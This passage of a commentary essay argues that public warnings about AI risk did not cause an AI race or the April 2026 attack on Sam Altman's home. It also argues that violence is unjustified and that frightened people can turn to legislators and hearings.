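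The events that look most like an AI race don't show that the warnings caused one. Amazon unveiled an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, the day after Amodei's November essay, but the model has more than a trillion parameters, so the company must have started developing it long before the essay. Trump announced on 19 September, a week after Amodei's first essay, that he intended to create an "AI Force", but he had been promoting AI construction since the start of his term. The heads of three rival companies agreed with the first essay, at least in public.

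The other worry is that emergency warnings could lead to violence. A person who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone, and that the law will be too slow to stop them, may convince himself that he is entitled to use force. Lawful campaigners also argue that ordinary politics is too slow, so they can't dismiss this worry as unrelated to them. But even if both beliefs were true, they wouldn't justify violence, because an attack on one executive would not stop his company or its competitors, and it would discredit the people trying to persuade legislators.

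Someone attacked Sam Altman's home in April 2026, five months before the September warnings, so those warnings can't have caused the attack. Earlier warnings had been public for years, but finding out whether they influenced the attacker would take evidence of the attacker's motives. Even a clear statement of those motives would describe only one of the millions of people who had heard the same warnings. Campaigners can openly reject violence without waiting for that evidence, and can tell frightened people about hearings to attend or legislators to write to.
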